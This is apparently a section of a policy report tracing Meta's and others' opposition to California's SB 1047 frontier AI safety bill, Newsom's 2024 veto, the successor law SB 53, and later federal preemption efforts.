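The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The first description seems more accurate for frontier safety rules, because none of the differences in the table would force a company to break one state's law to obey another's. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor can meet the strictest version of both requirements everywhere,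 at some extra cost.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can spare companies from conflicting state rules by overriding them, which lawyers call preemption. Congress has so far declined to do this for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act, which was broader than the three frontier laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President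 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objections of Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can still influence a legislature. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

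The FRONTIER Act would affect the frontier laws much more directly. As introduced in July, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers covering outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. But the bill would not necessarily be gentler on Meta than SB 1047. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, subject to later court review, whereas SB 1047 would have required California's Attorney General to persuade a judge first.

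According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, none of the AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. In late November the state laws were still in place, and Democrats were about to take control of the House. On November 19 Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act to use "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state rules but leave more protective ones standing. Because any state could still go beyond this national minimum, even a federal law might not bring the uniform rules that Meta wanted.

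## The wider opposition and the veto

### The argument before Meta's letter

By the time Sherman wrote to Wiener in late June 2024, trade associations had been making the same case to the legislature for weeks. On May 8, ten of them, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee to oppose the bill. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, signed and published the letter. The associations warned that developers might be liable "for downstream uses over which they have no control", and that this liability would make it harder to release models openly.

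All four claims in Sherman's summary sentence appear in this letter in some form. The associations called the bill's standards vague and perhaps infeasible, asked California to wait until the National Institute of Standards and Technology had finished its own, and warned of fractured regulation. They also thought the bill could leave Californians more vulnerable, because it would slow companies building defenses against dangerous models from elsewhere. Sherman may have meant something similar by writing that the bill would make AI less safe.

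One of their complaints was more specific than anything journalists quoted from Meta. The bill required developers to report safety incidents, but the developer of an open model could learn of every incident only by monitoring every use of every copy. The June committee amendments largely addressed this complaint by limiting the reporting duty for derivative models to those the developer controlled.

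Meta was already represented in the debate through the AI Alliance, a coalition it had launched with IBM and more than 50 other founding members. In May, the AI Alliance publicly raised concerns that the bill could burden open-source development and limit startups' access to advanced models. According to Bloomberg Law, the coalition argued in an open letter that companies have little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it.

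On June 14, ALEC Action (2024), a conservative advocacy group, and representatives of eight organizations warned in another letter that the bill would curtail open-source models by exposing developers to civil and criminal liability. Four days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) published the Chamber of Commerce's argument about downstream uses and listed 19 registered opponents, most of them trade associations. Neither Meta nor any other leading AI developer was on the list.

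Y Combinator first took a public position that week. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a Politico story of June 21, reported that about half of the startups Y Combinator supported worked on AI, and that its founders had put their letter together in less than 48 hours. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024), the incubator argued that the bill could hamper the growth of open-source AI. Meta's letter probably came four days after the Politico story.

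Sherman's letter added little to the argument against the bill, but it came from the company that would decide whether to keep releasing Llama. A trade association could only guess that the bill would discourage open releases, whereas Meta was predicting its own behavior. This made the warning more credible, although Meta also had an obvious interest in making it.

### The argument after the letter

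Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. In its own letter, Google shared Meta's concern about liability for other people's misuse. Over the summer the open-source objection also spread beyond the technology industry.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7. She explained that she rarely commented on state legislation but had not expected this bill to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She defended open source on different grounds from Sherman, writing that most of the discoveries behind modern AI had come through open source and open science, so the bill could have a "pernicious impact" on American competitiveness (quoted by the California Chamber's news service, CalChamber, 2024). She also thought the bill focused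 on hypothetical existential risks and neglected existing problems such as misinformation and discrimination.

The next day Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI sent the letter questioning whether developers could give assurances about modified copies. It went to Newsom's office as well as to Wiener and the Assembly (Mozilla, 2024). On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed.

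It is hard to tell how much of this opposition Meta's letter caused. Meta's ties to some of the groups are documented. It co-founded the AI Alliance and belonged to the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that had opposed the bill since March. Those ties could explain why their arguments sounded alike. But the trade associations had used the same language before Sherman did, and anyone who worked with open models could have spotted the problem by reading the bill, so the similar wording is not good evidence that Lofgren or Mozilla took their position from Meta.

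### Anthropic and the August amendments

Anthropic had a clearer effect on the bill. In a letter dated July 23, its state and local policy lead, Hank Dempsey, asked Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, chair of the Appropriations Committee, for changes to the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes and to drop enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic signaled that it could support the bill with such changes.

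Wiener amended the bill on August 15 and said the new version took Anthropic's concerns into account. It limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat and loosened the developer's legal duty. It also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and the Frontier Model Division, so developers would send their safety protocols to the Attorney General. Like Anthropic, the trade associations had criticized both provisions. Their May letter called the division's purview ambiguous and objected to making developers certify under penalty of perjury something they could hardly know for certain.

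Meta declined to discuss the amendments. A week earlier, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had told the newspaper's editorial board that Meta agreed with Wiener's goals but remained worried about SB 1047's effect on innovation, "particularly on open source innovation". He also called it "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", which suggests Meta did not expect amendments to satisfy it.

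The companies' different products probably explain much of this. Anthropic kept its models on its own servers and had ways of preventing a catastrophe after release, so it could reasonably prefer a law that punished developers after one occurred. Meta had no such control over downloaded copies, so delaying enforcement until after the harm did little to address its complaint.

Wiener had tried to address the open-source objection more directly. According to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), he pointed to the narrower shutdown duty and the limit on responsibility for heavily modified models. Both provisions were already in the committee's June text, so they don't show that Meta's letter changed the bill.

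Other opponents also still opposed the bill after it was amended. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI institute, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance". SIIA welcomed some of the changes but still wanted the federal government to take the lead.

### Supporters and the final votes

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored the bill. By June about 40 organizations had registered their support, including the Service Employees International Union's California council and several AI safety research groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered its support if the legislature amended the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, backed it, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

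Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 after the August amendments, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Employees of AI companies, including Meta, also wrote to Newsom in favor of the bill, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the same article. Only one senator had voted against it in May. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Supporters had enough votes in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly, so in practice the decision was Newsom's.

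### Lobbying the governor

Both sides lobbied Newsom's office heavily during the month he had to decide, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. Meta's part in this is hard to establish. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the legislature, the governor's office and state agencies in the first half of 2024. The spending also covered dozens of other policies, and the period ended two months before the bill reached Newsom. The newspaper did not report any meeting or letter between Meta and the governor.

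Consumer Watchdog claimed that Meta was among the companies that "lobbied Newsom's office to kill" the bill. This may be true, but the same sentence also lists Anthropic, which is inconsistent with Anthropic's cautious support for the bill. The evidence about some other opponents is better. CalMatters (2024) found that Google had disclosed lobbying the governor's office in the third quarter, though the filing did not show how much it spent on SB 1047. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a commentary critical of the veto, reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist.

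Groups connected to Meta publicly pressed for a veto. The AI Alliance issued a statement supporting one, and the Chamber of Progress signed a coalition letter to Newsom, which it announced in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was a prominent opponent of the bill. *A victory for innovation and open source*, an essay celebrating the veto, listed him among the people who were "instrumental in defeating the bill", along with Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

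On September 6 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent Newsom the most detailed of these requests, on behalf of 14 organizations. The Chamber gave the example of someone fine-tuning a model on chemical or biological weapons data that the original developer never used. It also compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine, and then holding the designer "automatically liable" for any harm. The problem in the fine-tuning example was real, but the engine comparison overstated the developer's liability, as Sherman's letter had.

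Newsom had heard the open-source argument by September 17. Lazzaro's *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge* (2024) reported that, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he expressed concern about "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quoted him as saying of California's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." Newsom did not say who had persuaded him, and by then he could have heard the argument from Meta, Mozilla, members of Congress or several trade associations.

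Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, suggested to KQED that an official who could not judge the technical arguments might have found a veto safer when so many people in the industry were warning of harm. If Kousser is right, the number of opponents mattered more than any one letter, and Meta contributed by adding a well-known name to the opposition.

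### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his message to the state Senate (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to regulate. SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he warned could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The bill also did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In his view, it would have imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system.

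The veto message also calls for rules that can adapt as the technology changes and are based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. It warns against curtailing useful innovation. It does not mention open source, open weights, startups or developers' liability for what others do with their models. The table compares the message's reasoning with the objections journalists quoted from Sherman's letter.

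| Meta's objection | Newsom's message |
|---|---|
| Developers would be liable for other people's misuse | No mention |
| The bill would endanger open-source models | No mention |
| The required testing standards did not exist | Partial agreement: solutions were "rapidly evolving" and federal guidance was still in development |
| State rules would fragment regulation | Disagreement: a California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
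| The bill would deter innovation in California | Agreement that it might curtail innovation |
| The bill would make AI less safe | A different concern, that the public might feel safer than it was |

Newsom's main criticism is closer to the trade associations' letters than to anything quoted from Meta's. In May the associations wrote that the bill equated size with risk, making it both too broad and too narrow, and that it regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. The Chamber of Commerce repeated the point about size in September. The associations had sent a copy of their May letter to the governor's legislative office, so Newsom's staff had access to the argument, but it was a common criticism and they may have reached it independently.

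Newsom's complaint that the bill focused only on the largest models could have led to a law that Meta liked less, because one that also covered smaller dangerous models might have applied to some of the Llama models Meta had already released. His interest in how people use AI suited Meta better, because rules about high-risk uses would put more of the burden on the businesses that deploy a model. However, such rules would do little about the harms SB 1047 was written to prevent, since someone using a downloaded model to help make a biological weapon would not register it as a high-risk use.

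Newsom also said in his veto message that the state should not wait for a disaster. He wrote that California must adopt safety protocols and that there must be severe, enforceable consequences for "bad actors", but he did not specify whether he meant careless developers or malicious users. Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

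### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's critics, and other experts on new safeguards. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Li ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million. Newsom's announcement led to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September.

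An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The new law kept the idea of a written safety plan, but large developers now publish the plan themselves and must follow it. They also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also kept whistleblower protections and SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster.

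SB 53 dropped almost all the provisions behind Meta's complaint about liability. It does not ban the release of dangerous models, require reasonable care to prevent misuse, or require developers to be able to shut a model down. According to the committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standard for managing catastrophic risk and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage that risk. A developer can be penalized for breaking its own published plan or making false statements about it, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft.

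SB 53 still applies to open-weight models. It defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to copy or modify, so Meta would have to publish a risk report when it released the weights of a frontier model. But the law would not make Meta pay damages if someone else later misused a copy. Anyone harmed could still try to sue under ordinary tort law.

The final law therefore addressed Meta's main objection more fully than Newsom's. SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold, even though Newsom had criticized the earlier bill for focusing on size. It replaced the cost threshold with a test of company revenue, and it does not limit developers' duties to high-risk uses. It partly provides the adaptability Newsom wanted, since a state department must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions.

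Anthropic supported SB 53. The Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature made further changes. Meta avoided taking a public position while the bill was on Newsom's desk. According to ArcaMax, Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland did not comment on whether the company opposed any of the bills then before the governor, but said states had proposed many poorly drafted bills. The same month, Meta launched a political action committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support the technology industry.
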